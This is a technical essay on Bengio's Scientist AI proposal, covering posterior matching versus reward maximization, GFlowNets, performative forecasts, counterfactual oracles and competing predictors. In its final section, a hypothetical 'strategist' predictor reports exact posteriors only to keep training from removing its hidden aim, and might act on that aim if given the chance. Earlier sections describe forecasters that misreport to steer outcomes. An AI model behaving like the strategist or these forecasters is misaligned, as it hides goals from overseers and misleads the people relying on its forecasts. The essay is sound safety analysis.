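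Bengio suggested checking for drift by comparing the latents' meanings with those in an ordinary language model. This could expose a bizarre meaning, but a latent that tracks what people would say might well pass, because ordinary language models learn from what people say. The 2026 paper proposes the more direct test of comparing answers about a claim in its factual form with answers about whether someone asserted it. To score the factual answers, testers need cases where people are wrong and the truth is known, so they cannot run the test on questions where nobody yet knows that the common opinion is mistaken.

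## Reward maximization compared with posterior matching

Bengio and colleagues present matching the posterior as an alternative to reward maximization, the usual objective of reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes those with high rewards more frequent. The network's policy is its probability distribution over actions, which can be single moves or whole texts. In their 2025 paper, they write that reward maximization can end at any locally best policy, whereas reward matching looks for all the ways in which the reward can be high. This point concerns overconfidence. A goal-seeking objective can also have a unique optimum, so the mathematics does not support extending the point into a test for agency, on which goal-seeking objectives leave a system free to choose and posterior matching does not.

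### What plain maximization leaves free

Suppose an instruction has three possible interpretations with posterior weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an action is harmful only under the third. A policy that matches the weights gives the harmful interpretation a probability of 20%. If the weight is instead a reward to maximize, the best policy always picks the first interpretation, so its output doesn't reflect the risk of harm. This is a real advantage of posterior matching, and the one Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

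A policy's expected reward is Σ π(x) r(x), where π(x) is the policy's probability for action x and r(x) is the reward. Moving probability from a worse action to a better one always raises this sum, so if a single action has the highest reward, the only optimal policy is to choose it every time. When several actions tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that a language model that fully maximized its reward would write the same highest-scoring text every time. They call this distribution collapse, and neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it. In practice, the model's text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

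### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers therefore usually add a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, and a reward model learns to predict which text they prefer. The language model then trains to raise the predicted reward, while a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting policy π₀:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from the factor β, this is the variational objective for Bayes' rule with its sign reversed and r(x)/β in place of the log likelihood. The optimum is therefore

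π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The same algebra as for Bayes' rule turns the objective into

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

so the optimum is unique for any reward function, even one with ties. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, with x standing for a whole sequence of states.

Suppose two actions start out equally likely and have rewards 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the first action gets a weight of e² = 7.39 and the second a weight of 1, so the optimal probability of the first action is 7.39/8.39 = 0.881. This gives an objective of 0.717, compared with 0.653 for always picking the first action and 0.5 for keeping the starting probabilities. The table gives the optimal probability of the first action for other values of β, and for two actions with equal rewards.

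| Objective | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.622 | 0.5 |

Even a weak penalty makes the optimum unique, but with β = 0.1 the policy still puts almost as much probability on the highest-reward outputs as a policy that only maximizes reward.

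### Rewards as log likelihoods

If the reward is a log likelihood and β is 1, the optimum is the Bayesian posterior. For the two equally likely coins, the rewards after one head are ln 0.8 and ln 0.2, so the optimal policy chooses the 0.8 coin with probability 0.8.

Korbak and colleagues also apply the identity in the other direction. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the optimum, so we can make all rewards zero or negative, and exp(r(x)/β) then lies between 0 and 1 like a probability. In the example with β = 0.5, subtracting 1 from the rewards of 1 and 0 gives probabilities of 1 and 0.135. The optimal policy, which chooses the first action with probability 0.881, is therefore the exact posterior after an event that always follows the first action and follows the second with probability 0.135. Korbak and colleagues call the corresponding event in their derivation "optimality".

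Any bounded reward thus defines a posterior, whether the reward is for accuracy, profit or flattery. But this posterior is conditioned on an optimality event that nobody observed, unlike the coin landing heads. The event is only a way of writing down what the designer wants.

Language models trained on human feedback therefore complicate an argument from uniqueness. Bengio and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the hidden goal-seeking they fear to this kind of training, because it rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators. But with the KL penalty, the objective has a single optimum of Bayesian form. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same result to describe fine-tuning as an update of the pre-trained model, with a strong penalty producing a modest update. It also cautions that, in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training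 once the policy has moved a certain distance.

The identity describes only the optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why, in training runs, the expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

### GFlowNets as reinforcement learning

GFlowNets, which the Scientist AI would mainly use, are trained by a form of reinforcement learning, even though their objective may seem to be of a different kind. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a fixed backward policy.

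Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus with coefficient λ to the reward at each step. With n options, this bonus equals λ ln n minus λ times the KL divergence from a uniform choice, so it is mathematically similar to the KL penalty. The optimal policy takes each complete path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/λ).

Suppose we set λ = 1 and give a reward of ln R(x) for finishing object x, where R(x) is its GFlowNet score. Each path to x then has probability proportional to R(x), so an object with many paths appears too often. In the small graph with states a and b, object x has score 3 and two paths, and y has score 1 and one path. The policy produces x with probability 6/7 (0.857) instead of 0.75. Researchers knew of this bias from the first GFlowNet paper, and for some time believed the equivalence held only for graphs in which each state has one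 predecessor.

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the bias by adding a reward of ln P_B(s|s′) to each step from s to s′, where P_B is the backward policy. The total reward of a path τ to x is then ln R(x) + ln P_B(τ|x), so the path's probability is proportional to R(x) P_B(τ|x). The backward probabilities of all paths to x sum to one, so the probability of x is proportional to R(x). If each of the two paths to x has backward probability 1/2, each has weight 1.5, the path to y has weight 1, and x again has probability 3/4.

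Their proof also shows that the policies agree at every step. The value V(s) of a state is the highest expected total of future rewards and entropy bonuses, and it satisfies

V(s) = ln Σ exp [r(s, s′) + V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. At a finished object, the value is ln R(x), the logarithm of the flow that must arrive there. Suppose the value of each next state s′ is already known to equal ln F(s′), where F is the GFlowNet's flow. With the extra reward, the exponential is P_B(s|s′) F(s′), which is the flow along the step from s to s′. Adding up these flows gives F(s), so V(s) = ln F(s). The argument then works backwards through the graph until it reaches the start. In the example, the values are ln 1.5 at a, ln 2.5 at b and ln 4 at the start. The probability of moving to a is the ratio 1.5/4 = 0.375, the same as in the GFlowNet.

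Tiapkin and colleagues show that any policy's value at the start equals ln Z minus the KL divergence from its path distribution to the target's, so maximizing the adjusted reward is the same as matching the target. A policy that moves to b with probability 0.7 instead of 0.625 has a value 0.012 nats below the maximum. The KL divergence between its distribution over finished objects and the target's is 0.002 nats, and this endpoint divergence can never exceed the divergence between path distributions.

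*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to rewards given at intermediate steps and to tempered targets. It also shows that trajectory balance is equivalent to Path Consistency Learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, once the rewards include the correction. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, so the equivalence should be common ground in this debate. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) adds a link to standard reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus, by evaluating a random policy.

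The equivalence works in practice too. Tiapkin and colleagues applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Munchausen DQN, to grids where they could calculate the target exactly. With a uniform backward policy, it converged faster than all three GFlowNet losses they tried. When the GFlowNet could also learn its backward policy, a case the theorem does not cover, one of those losses sometimes overtook Munchausen DQN.

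### A GFlowNet objective with a task reward

Researchers have also used a GFlowNet loss for the ordinary purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to make a system succeed at tasks. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, trained language models to solve mathematics and programming problems with trajectory balance. The score of an answer y is

π₀(y) exp(βr(y))

where r(y) is a reward based on the outcome, such as whether the answer is correct. Here β multiplies the reward, so it is the reciprocal of the earlier β. For text written from left to right, the backward probabilities are all one. At zero loss, the model would therefore reach the same optimum as with a KL penalty.

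The table compares Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights after training with FlowRL or one of three common reinforcement learning methods. It gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Average accuracy, % | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.02 | 22.68 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.52 | 27.14 |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 38.34 |
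| PPO | 31.98 | 43.25 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 48.39 |

With the larger model, PPO beat FlowRL on two sets of competition problems, scoring 26.87% against 23.95% on AIME 2024 and 76.40% against 73.75% on AMC 2023. On programming contests, a separate 7-billion-weight model reached a Codeforces rating of 1,549 with FlowRL and 1,403 with PPO. A language model used to rate the variety of the solutions gave FlowRL nearly twice the score of the next-best method, which fits the claim that matching preserves alternative solutions.

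These results are weaker evidence about exact matching. To stabilize training on long answers, Zhu and colleagues divide the log probabilities by the length of the answer. Setting the modified loss to zero shows that this moves the optimum to

π₀(y) exp(|y| [βr(y) − ln Z])

where |y| is the length. If training makes a correct answer of 1,000 tokens three times as likely, it should make an equally correct one of 2,000 tokens nine times as likely. They also measure each reward relative to the other answers in a group of eight, so the target shifts as the model improves. And GRPO, as they write it, has a KL penalty of its own, which means the comparison doesn't isolate matching from maximization.

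For the safety argument, the choice of reward matters more than how much the GFlowNet outperforms PPO. The reward here is for correct answers, but the same loss could be used with a reward for sales or votes. A GFlowNet trained that way would still sample outputs in proportion to their reward, cover many ways of succeeding, and have a unique optimum, but it would also pursue a goal.

### What the target depends on

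A unique optimum therefore does not distinguish agents from predictors. A goal-seeking target and a goal-free one can even be numerically identical. Suppose two coins land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and two systems each name one of the coins after a head, starting from equal probabilities. The first system's reward is the log likelihood of heads under the coin it names. The second system's reward is the log probability that a listener will place a bet after hearing the name. The listener bets with probability 0.8 if the system names the 0.8 coin and 0.2 if it names the other. With β = 1, both systems have the same unique optimum, which is to name the 0.8 coin with probability 0.8.

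If a different listener bets with probability 0.3 after hearing about the 0.8 coin and 0.6 after hearing about the other, the first system's optimum stays at 0.8, but the second system's falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third, because its target depends on what the answer causes.

Defenders of Scientist AI rely on a distinction of this kind. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if the prior, the model class and the data determine its outputs, without any preference about the effects of an answer. They therefore require consequence-invariant training, which never favours a predictor for the effects its deployed answers would have. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains to general readers that the training signal depends only on how well the probabilities match a fixed dataset.

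Training on a fixed dataset supports the safety claim much better than uniqueness does, but it is not enough on its own. A reward model can also learn from a fixed set of past human comparisons and then stay frozen while the language model trains against it. No deployed answer affects this training, yet the language model learns to produce answers that people are likely to approve of, because the reward model's scores stand in for their approval.

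The requirement has to cover what the score means as well as where the data come from. When a system calculates a posterior, a comparison in which someone preferred a flattering text is evidence about that person's taste. If the developer scores the system's own answers by predicted approval, satisfying that taste becomes a goal. The 2026 paper therefore requires the posterior as the target and excludes rewards that create a preference for future states of the world.

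### Predicting consequences and selection for consequences

A training target can forecast an answer's effects without depending on them. In human feedback training, the reward model predicts the probability of approval, and that probability is part of the objective that trains the language model to obtain approval.

LawZero gives an example of how the Scientist AI would keep these roles apart. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a probability of 55%. The surrounding program then queries the predictor for the probability of harm if it releases that number and if it releases nothing. If the predictor puts the risk from release at 30%, the program withholds the answer. Both numbers are forecasts, and the second does not change the first. A network trained to prevent harm might instead report 5% to discourage the user,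 which would make its estimates unreliable.

In LawZero's design, the program that decides whether to release the estimate still chooses on the basis of consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept this and want such choices to be made in explicit code that people can audit. The program can only release or withhold the estimate, not replace it with a more useful falsehood.

An honest predictor can become part of a capable agent. For example, a network trained to estimate the probability that a chess move leads to a win may never have been rewarded for winning, but a few lines of code that always play its highest-rated move turn it into a player that tries to win. The 2025 paper warns of the same danger when a user repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carries out the answers. The 2026 paper limits its guarantees to misalignment and agency that arise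 within the predictor, and states that they do not prevent people from using it as part of an agentic system.

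## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The proof that the log loss has a single minimizer assumes that the true probability stays fixed as the reported probability varies. That assumption can fail once people read the forecast. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run may start one, and a crime forecast may lead police to send patrols that prevent the crime. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956 and that most work on scoring rules since then has relied on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence their own target in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

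### A forecast that raises its own probability

Suppose that publishing the forecast q makes an event happen with probability

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it is still correct after publication, so that f(q) = q. Here only 0.5 qualifies. The expected log loss is

L(q) = −f(q) ln q − [1 − f(q)] ln(1 − q)

| Published forecast | True probability after publication | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
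|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | infinite | 0.200 |
| 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.665 | 0.228 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0.232 |
| 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.665 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.800 | infinite | 0.200 |

The honest forecast of 0.5 has a higher log loss than any other report close to it. Publishing 0.8 makes the event more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the 0.12 error in the forecast raises it. The log loss has two minima, near 0.165 and 0.835, and neither is an accurate forecast, so the optimal report is neither honest nor unique. Under the Brier score, the best reports are 0 and 1, which falsely claim certainty.

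The slope of the log loss separates the two effects:

dL/dq = [q − f(q)] / [q(1 − q)] − f′(q) ln[q/(1 − q)]

The term with q − f(q) is the ordinary incentive for accuracy, and it is zero only at a fixed point. The term with f′(q) is the gain from changing the event's probability. At a fixed point, this second term is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or the fixed point is 0.5. At any other fixed point, the forecaster can lower the loss by moving the forecast away from that point, which makes it inaccurate.

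When a forecast affects the event it predicts, the expected log loss can have a unique minimum at a forecast that doesn't match the resulting probability. Suppose that after a forecast of q, an accident happens with probability f(q) = 0.1 + 0.5q. The only forecast that equals the resulting probability is 0.2. The expected log loss has its single minimum at about 0.054, and after that forecast the accident happens with probability 0.127, more than twice the reported risk.

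### How large the errors are

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating a yes/no event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that changing to another strictly proper rule does not remove the problem. For every such rule and every forecast that gives each outcome a positive probability, there is some influence f that makes this forecast the only fixed point, even though a different report has a better expected score. This holds even if a change in q always changes the event's probability by a smaller amount. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that such a fixed point is also the best report is zero.

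They also bound the error. In the yes/no case, let G be the convex function that defines the scoring rule. At a best report,

|q − f(q)| ≤ |f′(q)| × |G′(q)| / G″(q)

For the Brier score, the last factor is |q − 0.5|, so the error is at most half the slope of f. If each additional point in the forecast moves the event's probability by a tenth of a point, the report can be wrong by up to five percentage points. For the log loss, the same formula gives an error of at most about 0.22 times the slope. The slope in the first example is 0.6, which gives 0.134, the gap between 0.835 and 0.701.

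Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the Brier score and randomly generated linear influences. In the 948 runs that finished, the average Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting true probabilities was 0.100, and a quarter of the runs had a distance above 0.138. The random influences were probably stronger than those of most real forecasts, so these figures are less informative than the bounds.

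By the formula, the error is smaller when G′/G″ is smaller. If G′(q) = e^(Kq), the ratio is 1/K, so a large enough K makes the error as small as we like. In the 0.2 + 0.6q example, K = 60 gives a unique best report of 0.525, after which the true probability is 0.515. But a small misreport near 2/3 then has about 22,000 times the penalty of the same misreport near 1/2, so a network trained this way would learn very little about events with probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with comparable accuracy has such extreme differences in its penalties. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule makes the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error one can guarantee grows in proportion to the influence.

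### Stable and optimal forecasts

These results assume that the forecaster accounts for its own influence. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution. As before, S(q, p) is the expected penalty for reporting q when the truth is p. A performatively optimal forecast minimizes S(q, f(q)), where the truth changes with the report. A performatively stable forecast q* minimizes S(q, f(q*)) over q, with the truth fixed at the value q* produces. Under a strictly proper rule, the only minimizer is q = f(q*), so a stable forecast is always self-consistent.

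Retraining on recorded outcomes can lead to a stable forecast. If we publish 0.9 in the first example, the event happens 74% of the time. A forecaster fitted to those outcomes publishes 0.74, the next publishes 0.644, and the sequence approaches 0.5. Each fit treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, which drops the f′(q) part of the slope. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges to a stable point whose loss is nearly minimal. In this example, the loss at the stable point is 0.693, compared with 0.665 at the optimum.

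There may be several stable forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, with

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Retraining ends at 0.1 if it starts from 0.59 and at 0.9 if it starts from 0.61, so the bank's future depends on an arbitrary starting value.

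There may also be no forecast that matches the outcome it leads to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 70% or less is therefore too low, since the patient gets no extra care, and a higher forecast is too high. Retraining moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The performatively optimal forecast is exactly 70%, at which the hospital withholds the extra care and the patient's risk stays at 90%.

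*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible in a suitable sense, no matter how forecasts influence events, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. The hospital example shows how both can be true. If five of every seven forecasts are exactly 70% and the other two are slightly higher, then 70% of these patients die. The forecasts are accurate on average, but most of the patients go without care that would probably have saved them.

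### Scoring only the forecasts nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to score a question-answering system only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and pays a reward based on a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, the system's reward is zero, and it shuts down before people see the answer. The total reward is therefore

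R = I × S

where I is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is the score, here counted as a reward. In the cases that count, the answer cannot affect the event, so f′ is zero and strict propriety applies again. The unique best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast.

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if no forecast appeared, but people usually want to know what will happen after they read it. Suppose the event in the first example has probability 0.3 if no forecast appears. The oracle reports 0.3, and when people read this, the probability becomes 0.38. Armstrong and O'Rourke observed the same gap in an experiment with a small network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell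 to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6.

This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when we ask about future risks, we want forecasts that prove false because people acted on them. A counterfactual oracle describes the disaster that would happen if nobody heard the warning. It misses harm that the answer itself would cause, because it always forecasts a world without the answer.

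The method also has practical drawbacks. The system learns only from erased answers, which are useless to the people who asked. An automatic system has to be able to check the outcome, so if the question is whether a treatment works, someone must try the treatment even when the answer has been erased. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The system must also be unable to tell in advance whether an answer will be erased. If it could, its published answers would not affect its reward, and the objective would not constrain them at all. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that erases answers only within the model the system uses for planning, so no real answers are lost.

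### Competition between predictors

A decision maker can remove much of a forecast's influence by asking for conditional forecasts, one for each action she might take. But the forecasts then affect which action she chooses. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which action A leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If a single forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, she chooses A and his expected log loss is 0.693. If he reports 0.2 for A instead, she chooses B, and his expected loss falls to 0.562 because B's outcome is more predictable. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when one forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best.

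Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each one his own score minus the average score of the others. Moving the decision to a more predictable action raises everyone's score equally, so the gain cancels. The decision maker also considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for A, so she chooses B and each has a net score of zero. If either one instead reports the true 0.5, she switches to A and he beats his rival by 0.223 nats. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only his own report, so the joint lie is not an equilibrium.

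Hudson proves that under this rule, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and that the decision maker takes her best action in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this for all preferences she might have, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The equilibrium fixes the forecast for the action taken, but forecasts for the other actions remain partly free. In the example, both forecasters could report any number between about 0.08 and 0.5 for B, whose true value is 0.25, and neither could gain by correcting it. The decision maker can remove this freedom by sometimes choosing at random among actions she finds acceptable. She also has to describe the actions in enough detail, because if she asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast can still influence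 what she orders. More detail means more actions to compare, but Hudson shows that repeated halving finds the best of 1,000 in about ten rounds.

Hudson tested the idea on an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training included the effect of each forecast on the decision maker's choice. Without competition, the network became more accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving early, at a lower level than with competition. Networks that competed under the zero-sum objective improved on both measures.

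In a further test, Hudson began with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as blocking the training signal that passes through the decision, which is unsurprising because the two produce nearly identical updates. Competition between two slightly different versions of the network removed the manipulation faster and more completely. The theorems assume that all forecasters know the same true probabilities. The experiments do not yet show that the method works outside a toy environment.

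### Published forecasts as interventions

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues make the published forecast part of the question. They write Q for the trained predictor and Q̃ for what the surrounding program releases. Their Requirement 3.28 asks the predictor to answer questions of the form

r = Q(event | context, do(Q̃ = q))

which means "how likely is the event if the program publishes q?" The notation do(·), from causal modelling, marks a value that someone sets from outside. If we merely learn that a well-informed forecaster published 0.8, this is evidence about whatever led her to that number. If we set the published number to 0.8 ourselves, it tells us nothing about the past and can only change what follows. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) likewise treats the deployment of a predictive model as an intervention.

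In the first example, the right answer to the question with q = 0.8 is 0.68. The expected log loss for that question is

−0.68 ln r − 0.32 ln(1 − r)

and its only minimum is at r = 0.68. The published number q belongs to the question, while r is the answer, so changing r does not change the event. The earlier failure came from forcing q and r to be the same number before minimizing. Requirement 3.28 also blocks any training signal from passing back through the published forecast into the predictor, which rules out the f′(q) part of the slope.

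The posterior remains unique because it depends on the prior and on a dataset that is complete before anyone publishes the new predictor's answers, so its definition contains no fixed-point equation. Bengio and colleagues exclude causal models in which a run's published predictions cause that run's own data. Given the prior and the data, Bayes' rule assigns one probability to each question whose condition is possible, including questions about the effects of publication.

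This remedy requires the predictor to know how people react to forecasts, and old records may contain little evidence about that. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the dataset. They also assume that the mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past. They acknowledge that the language in which they define their model does not yet include expressions with do(·), and they leave adding them to later work.

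### Who chooses the number to publish

A user who asks for a single forecast still needs a single number. Definition 3.41 of the paper gives the condition for a coherent one:

q = Q(event | context, do(Q̃ = q))

The outside program can look for a solution by querying the predictor at many values of q. With an accurate predictor, it would find 0.5 in the first example. If the predictor overestimates the probability by 0.05 for every q, the program publishes 0.625, and the event then happens with probability 0.575.

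For the bank, the program finds three fixed points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three are honest forecasts, and choosing one determines how likely a bank run will be. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice, like the decision to release or withhold an answer, to the outside program's explicit, auditable rules. They allow a rule that prefers the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which would select 0.1 if a bank run counts as harm. By contrast, a system trained to minimize its loss after publication would favour whichever forecast makes the event most predictable. At the bank's fixed points, the expected log loss is 0.325 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.673 for 0.6.

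When no self-consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues let the program publish one that comes close to satisfying the condition. This rule works poorly in the hospital example. A forecast of exactly 70% misses the true risk by 20 points, while any higher forecast misses it by at least 50, so the program would publish 70% and the patient would get no extra care. A rule that takes predicted harm into account could avoid this. Better still, the hospital could ask for the risk with and without extra care, learn that it is 20% with it and 90% without it, and drop the threshold.

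### Retraining on what happened after publication

A fixed dataset soon becomes outdated, so the developer will want to train a new predictor on more recent records, some of which will describe events that the old predictor influenced. This may reopen the loop in which forecasts shape the data used to train later predictors. In the bank example, the first published forecast can determine which of two futures every later dataset records.

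Bengio and colleagues answer that developers may use events that occur after a forecast is published only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run, never to reward or penalize the predictor whose forecasts influenced them. A predictor therefore earns no reward in its own training for shaping future data. Developers also may not choose among saved versions of a predictor by measuring their errors after deployment. The paper formalizes this neutrality by requiring that training stay the same when futures that the prior treats as equivalent are exchanged.

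This answer is sufficient for a single run, because the new posterior is as unique as the old one. Records that include the published forecasts also help the new predictor, since a case in which 0.8 was published is evidence about f(0.8). A new predictor that ignored publication would mistake 0.68 for the event's natural probability. But the new dataset still depends on the old forecasts, and the answer assumes that developers keep the runs separate. Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor through continuing interaction, with feedback from the consequences, would bring back the selection pressure they want to exclude.

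Selection can also happen outside training. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways predictors could come to exploit their influence even if no training signal rewards it. Suppose customers compare two suppliers by their average log loss on real events, all of which respond to forecasts as in the first example. The supplier that publishes 0.835 has a loss of 0.665 and the honest one has 0.693, so customers would tend to pick the dishonest supplier. They could catch it by checking calibration, because events it forecasts at 83.5% happen only 70% of the time. The same check would not expose a supplier that always published 0.9 in the bank example when it could have published 0.1, because both forecasts are calibrated.

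## An exactly optimal predictor with an agent inside

The difficulties so far came from a wrong target, training that missed the minimum, or an event that depends on its own forecast. Suppose a developer has avoided all three, and the trained predictor reports the exact posterior for every question. Its answers are then as good as the prior and the data allow, but the process that produces them may still pursue a goal.

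### Two predictors with the same answers

Imagine two such predictors, a calculator and a strategist. Both work out the posterior. The calculator reports it, while the strategist considers every possible report and picks the one that best serves an aim of its own. Suppose the strategist wants a factory to replace a machine, and the managers will do so if the forecast probability of a jam is above 0.75. The correct forecast is 0.7. Reporting 0.8 would get the machine replaced, but it would also raise the expected log loss by 0.028 nats, and training would adjust the weights responsible. The strategist expects such adjustments to remove its aim eventually. Because it is never sure that training has ended, it reports 0.7, and for similar reasons it reports the exact posterior on every other question.

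A scoring rule depends only on the report and the outcome, so no scoring rule can distinguish the two predictors. Both also get the same results on calibration checks, tests on new data, and comparisons with other networks that have reached the optimum.

Strict propriety therefore determines such a system's answers to questions that carry weight in training, but it does not show that the system has no goals. The strategist is a counterexample, because its answers are determined in this way and it still has goals. Bengio's statement that a Bayesian predictor has no hidden goals needs a further premise about which computations training produces.

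In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as a function that assigns a number to each question, so their formal definitions cannot distinguish the calculator from the strategist. Their formal test for consequence-invariance also depends only on answers. They prove that the exact posterior passes this test, so the strategist passes too. Informally, they call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The strategist is perfectly calibrated, but it is strategic in the ordinary sense because it might have answered differently if it had a different aim.

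Planning inside the network does not prove that it is a strategist. To forecast what a fraudster will try next, the calculator has to compute what would be a good plan for a fraudster. Bengio and colleagues write that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being one. The calculator uses the fraudster's plan as evidence about what the fraudster will do, while in the strategist some plan also controls what the network reports. An inspector who found machinery for planning would still have to establish whether it was used for forecasting or for controlling the reports.

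### Behaviour and inner process

In his 1981 essay *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argued that intelligence depends on how a system processes information as well as on what it does or would do. He imagined a machine with a table of every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and returns the next line. Because the table covers every possible input, the machine would pass any test of conversation within that hour, including tests that nobody runs. But it only looks up replies, and any intelligence in them is that of the people who filled the table.

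The lookup table in Block's argument could not fit in the universe, but the argument requires only that such a machine be conceivable, because it is meant to refute the view that intelligence is nothing more than intelligent behaviour. The same reasoning applies to goals. A lookup table, a system that calculates its answers honestly, and a system that answers as part of a scheme could all give identical answers to every possible question.

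A dispositional view of goals also separates the two predictors, provided that we consider situations other than answering questions. On this view, having a goal means being disposed to act in ways that bring something about. One could therefore object to the previous step that a system that would never slant an answer for the sake of an aim does not have that aim. Bengio and colleagues lean in this direction when they describe the recognizable mark of intention as reliably producing an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. The strategist's answers do not produce such an outcome. But its dispositions match the calculator's only when it is answering questions. If someone connected the network to a button that orders a new machine, the strategist might press it.

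### Networks that reach equal answers by unlike means

Trained networks give some evidence that different computations can produce the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. They used a standard transformer and a version with the attention mechanism replaced by a constant. Both learned to answer every sum correctly.

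The standard transformer used the Clock algorithm, which places each number on a circle and adds the two angles, just as 10 o'clock plus 3 hours gives 1 o'clock. The version without attention used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, so the network identifies the sum by the line. This fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre itself, so the network combines several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

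| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Standard transformer (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Sums answered correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's position affects the output in the same way as the same change to the second. The effects are the same under averaging but generally differ under the Clock algorithm's multiplication. Distance irrelevance is low when the network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which the Pizza algorithm predicts. Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

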